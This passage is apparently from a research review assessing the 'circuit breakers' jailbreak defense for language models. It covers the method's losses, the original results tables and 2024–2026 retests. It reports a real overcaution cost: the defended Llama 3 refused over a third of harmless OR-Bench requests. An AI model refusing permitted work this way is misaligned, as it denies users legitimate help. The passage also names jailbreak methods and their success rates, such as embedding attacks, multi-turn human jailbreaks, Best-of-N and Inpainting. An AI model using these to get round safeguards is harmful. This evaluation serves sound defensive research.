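The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two models start out identical, so the cosine starts at 1, and training turns the harmful states away from their original direction. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss is zero once the states reach a right angle and no longer turns them. The retain loss measures how far the states for ordinary text have moved, and training keeps that distance small.

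The weights on the two losses change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r .$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ is 10 and training lasts 150 steps. The rerouting loss starts at a weight of 10 and the retain loss at 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. So training first disrupts harmful states, then increasingly repairs any damage to ordinary ones.

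Zou and colleagues applied these losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters in the layers up to 20. This took 20 minutes on one A100, while R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s, nearly 400 times as many GPU-hours. When they gave the trained Llama 3 the opening of a harmful reply, its hidden states diverged sharply from those of the original model, starting at layer 10, before it had generated any text. After this divergence, the model often generates garbled or repetitive text.

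### What the 2024 results show

The main table covers ten test conditions on HarmBench behaviors. Attack figures are success rates in percent, so lower is better. "Open LLM" is the average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and "CB" stands for circuit breakers.

| | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with CB | R2D2 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with CB | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
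| Open LLM | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |
| Plain requests | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Multilingual | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
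| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Hidden-state edit | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Average ASR | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

#### Against R2D2

On Mistral, circuit breakers beat R2D2 on average ASR, MT-Bench and the Open LLM average. But R2D2 did better against GCG, which it was trained on, and against the multilingual attack. The GCG gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, assuming about 240 behaviors. The multilingual gap is largest in Thai, where the attack succeeded 12.8% of the time against circuit breakers and 1.7% against R2D2.

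Most of circuit breakers' lead over R2D2 in average capability also comes from one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Circuit breakers scored 67.0 on it and R2D2 scored 45.5. Without that test, the gap in the average shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.7. R2D2 scored higher on three of the six Open LLM tests, including MMLU (61.3 to 58.9).

The table does not include worst-case ASR, but its rows imply that it is at least 68.7% for R2D2 and between 23.3% and 97.8% for circuit breakers on Mistral. Circuit breakers probably lead on this measure too, because the 97.8% limit assumes that no two attacks succeed on the same request, which is very unlikely.

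#### Against the undefended models

On Llama 3, the worst-case attack success rate is at most 38.4% with circuit breakers and at least 91.2% without a defense. Circuit breakers clearly make the model more robust in these ten conditions.

Zou and colleagues report a capability loss of less than 1%, which is accurate for MT-Bench and the Open LLM average. But scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage, fell from 84.8 to 82.6 for Mistral and from 78.6 to 76.8 for Llama 3. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain either loss.

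Zou and colleagues also measured refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. The increase on Llama 3 is about 3.2 standard errors. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests. By the paper's own figures, circuit breakers extended the Pareto frontier but were not a Pareto improvement over undefended Llama 3.

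A simpler method came fairly close to matching circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to read the model's hidden states and stop the reply if those states looked harmful. They set its threshold so that it refused about as many WildChat requests as circuit breakers did. Over five test conditions on Llama 3, the average ASR was 6.8% with the probe, 3.1% with circuit breakers and 32.6% with neither. The attacks did not target the probe, so the comparison favors it. Still, much of the gain seems to come from detecting harmful states, regardless of how the defense then responds.

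#### Cygnet, images and agents

Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B, did better than the undefended model on every row of the table, which taken alone shows a Pareto improvement. It comes from Gray Swan AI, where several of the researchers worked. But Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling hidden states, so its scores don't isolate the effect of rerouting. The WildChat results also don't include Cygnet, and without a test of over-refusal, nobody can rule out that it achieved its zeros partly by refusing more.

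Zou and colleagues also applied rerouting to a model that reads images and to an AI agent that calls software functions. Attacks with altered images succeeded on 14.3% of harmful requests, down from 91.0%. When the researchers forced the agent to begin its reply with a function call, it carried out 14% of harmful requests, down from 82%. Ordinary performance changed little in both cases. The retests below used only text, and none checked these results.

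### The retests, from 2024 to 2026

The research group Confirm Labs published the first retest, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a few days after the code and models were released. In its tests, Llama 3 refused 4% of harmless requests from OR-Bench without circuit breakers and 38.5% with them.

This is compatible with the four-point rise on WildChat, because OR-Bench's requests all resemble harmful ones and such requests are rare in ordinary conversation. A nurse asking about overdoses might notice a large difference even if someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails would notice little. Some OR-Bench prompts are not clearly harmless, but that can't explain why refusals rose almost tenfold on the same prompts.

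The OR-Bench result is especially useful because XSTest can't fairly measure over-refusal here, since its prompts were in the retain set.

#### Embedding attacks

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024) repeated the embedding attack with three changes. The modified attack succeeded on every behavior against both released models. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3.

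The original results already showed one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. The embedding attack can change its inputs without limit, yet it failed on a fifth of behaviors even against undefended Llama 3, which suggests that its search was weak.

The average ASR can stay low even when one attack always succeeds. If the embedding attack's score on Llama 3 with circuit breakers is replaced with 100%, the average ASR over the ten conditions rises only from 3.8% to 12.9%, while the worst-case ASR rises to 100%.

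#### Cygnet under attack

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested Cygnet against human attackers in July and August 2024. In multi-turn conversations, they elicited 169 of 240 target behaviors (70.4%) before the circuit breaker triggered. They elicited another 17 by continuing afterward, which was possible through the API but not on the chat site. Automated attacks had a 0% success rate on the same set of behaviors, though the system prompts may have differed between the two tests. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so the result doesn't contradict it, but it shows how vulnerable Cygnet was to multi-turn attacks.

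*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024) tested Cygnet with up to 6,000 random variations of each request and succeeded on only 5% of behaviors. The success rate was far higher on the open circuit-breaker model, which suggests that Cygnet's undisclosed extra defenses helped. When the researchers changed the system instructions, the same attack succeeded on well over half of behaviors. They also saw Cygnet begin to refuse more often, even on harmless requests. Gray Swan may have changed the model during the tests, which is a common problem with testing a service instead of fixed weights.

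That same month, Zou and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference version has the same main table and Pareto claim.

#### Stronger searches over text

Retests in 2025 used text, which avoids the objection that users can't type embeddings. Ordinary GCG only searches for prompts that make the model start its reply by agreeing, so a circuit breaker can defeat it by interrupting the reply after that. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, changed GCG to search for prompts that make the reply as a whole harmful. On 200 HarmBench behaviors, this raised GCG's success rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 23%.

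Their abstract gives 50% instead of 23%. The 50% comes from a variant that reused replies from successful attacks on undefended Llama 3, and it covers only the behaviors on which those attacks had succeeded. The 23% is therefore the better figure to compare with the original results. On undefended Llama 3, the new search raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73%. Circuit breakers had seemed to cut GCG's success rate by a factor of about 18, but with the new search the factor was only about three.

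*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) tested circuit breakers on 50 harmful requests with attacks that exploit restrictions on a model's output format. The paper calls circuit breakers a meaningful defense when these attacks are used on their own, with no apparent loss of utility. But they were not enough against a format attack combined with a jailbreak prompt.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that an attacker they trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of HarmBench behaviors against circuit breakers. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the result. They gave no rate for the undefended model under the same attack, so the result shows that the defense fails but not how much harder it made the attack.

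Nasr and colleagues blame defenses' failures on training against fixed or weak attacks, and argue that only training that includes a search for attacks has produced meaningful robustness. This only partly fits circuit breakers. Rerouting lacks such a search, but it trains on harmful replies instead of known attacks. Including a search isn't sufficient either. CAT and targeted LAT both do, but Inpainting still succeeded against them on most behaviors in Hu and colleagues' tests.

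Those tests, from February 2026, are the most useful of the eight for comparing methods, because they used the same five attacks on the undefended model and on several rival defenses. Against circuit breakers, Best-of-N succeeded on 56% of behaviors and Inpainting on 92%, and at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 94%. Best-of-N never succeeded against CAT, targeted LAT or DAT.

### Whether embedding access is a realistic threat

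Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs" in the caption of the 2024 table. Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for proprietary models, but add that the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers. Chatbot customers can only send text, so they cannot run this attack. Someone who has the weights has easier options, such as retraining the model to remove the defense or downloading the undefended Llama 3.

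Later evidence supports the point that other defenses fail too. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". To compare the defenses usefully, the researchers had to limit the attacker to part of each embedding, for example 112 of 3,584 numbers on Gemma 2 9B. A 100% success rate for an unrestricted attack therefore can't show that circuit breakers are worse than other defenses.

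However, it does refute a claim by Zou and colleagues. In their introduction, they present the embedding and hidden-state attacks as stand-ins for the worst an attacker could do, and cite the low success rates as evidence of robustness. If these attacks are too unrealistic to count against the defense, their low success rates can't support it either. Derya and Sunar treat Schwinn and Geisler's result as part of the standard for new defenses based on hidden states, which seems right for any paper that claims robustness to attackers who have the model's weights.

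The reply also offers no protection against the later results. Best-of-N, Inpainting and Nasr and colleagues' attacker all submit text.

### Whether it is enough to make attacks harder

Another reply is that a defense can be worth having even if a determined attacker eventually gets through, because it makes each success take more time and money. If a defense lowers the chance of success per try from 10% to 1%, the attacker needs 100 tries on average instead of 10.

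That matters most when a provider is watching for attacks. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, gets the attacker banned with probability $f$, and otherwise changes nothing. The attacker then succeeds before being banned with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f}.$$

With $f=5\%$, this is 67% when $p=10\%$ and 17% when $p=1\%$. So a defense that would fail against unlimited tries can still stop most attackers when combined with monitoring. This combination helps much less when attackers can download the weights, because nobody can ban them. It also helps less if one prompt works for many requests, because the person who finds the prompt can share it.

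Nasr and colleagues deliberately set this question aside and ask only whether an attacker with plenty of computing power can break a defense. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness but too strict for a claim of improvement. They themselves say that detectors can be useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Circuit breakers should be useful for this too.

The retests give some support to the reply that circuit breakers increase the effort an attack requires. With the same number of search steps, Geisler and colleagues' attack succeeded on 23% of behaviors with circuit breakers and 73% without. In Hu and colleagues' tests, sending the plain request 1,000 times succeeded on 13% with them and 33% without. These results show that circuit breakers make some attacks harder, but not how many times more queries or computation an attacker needs. To measure that, researchers would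 have to keep attacking both models until the success rates matched, then compare the queries and computation used. They would also have to use the most efficient attack on each model, since a defense that makes GCG very inefficient adds little if Inpainting still works almost as well as before.

### Which parts of the claim survived

Other researchers have largely reproduced the original robustness results on Llama 3 for the attacks they repeated unchanged. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

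| Attack | Tested by | Undefended | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Zou and colleagues | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| GCG | Geisler and colleagues | 35 | 2 |
| GCG | Hu and colleagues | 39 | 3 |
| PAIR | Zou and colleagues | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | Hu and colleagues | 30 | 9 |

Hu and colleagues used a different list of behaviors and a different judge, which makes the agreement more convincing. The embedding attack is the exception, because it needed only three changes to succeed every time.

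The lead over R2D2 probably holds too, although none of these retests compared the two on Mistral. Dékány and colleagues measured success rates against R2D2 of 7.5% for PAIR and 15.0% for TAP, far below the original figures. Substituting these rates would still leave R2D2's average ASR at about 21%, more than twice that of circuit breakers. This ranking applies to the average over the original attacks, not to each attack.

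Circuit breakers preserve the model's capability but not its willingness to answer harmless requests. In Hu and colleagues' tests, they left scores on MMLU and both sets of ARC questions within 0.3 points of undefended Llama 3, a better result than targeted LAT or MixAT. But the model with circuit breakers refused more than a third of OR-Bench's harmless requests, which clearly contradicts the claim in Zou and colleagues' abstract that the method protects models "without sacrificing utility". These refusals may also account for some of the robustness, since a model that refuses anything suspicious will block more attacks.

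Robustness to unseen attacks was the most ambitious part of the claim, and it has held up worst. It is still true in a weak sense, since Hu and colleagues found that circuit breakers lowered the success rates of all five attacks, including two that Zou and colleagues had not tried. But Inpainting's success rate fell only from 98% to 92%, and Nasr and colleagues' attacker succeeded on every behavior. These results don't fit any reasonable reading of Zou and colleagues' phrase "high reliability against unseen attacks".

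Circuit breakers' position on the frontier has also changed. In 2024, they balanced capability and average robustness better than R2D2. By 2026, the version of DAT trained only on sampled prompts had a lower worst-case ASR than circuit breakers (88% versus 94%) and scored slightly higher on MMLU and both sets of ARC questions. It dominates circuit breakers on those four measures, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. But GCG and Best-of-N broke it much more easily than circuit breakers, so a developer who expected mainly those attacks would still have had reason to choose circuit breakers.
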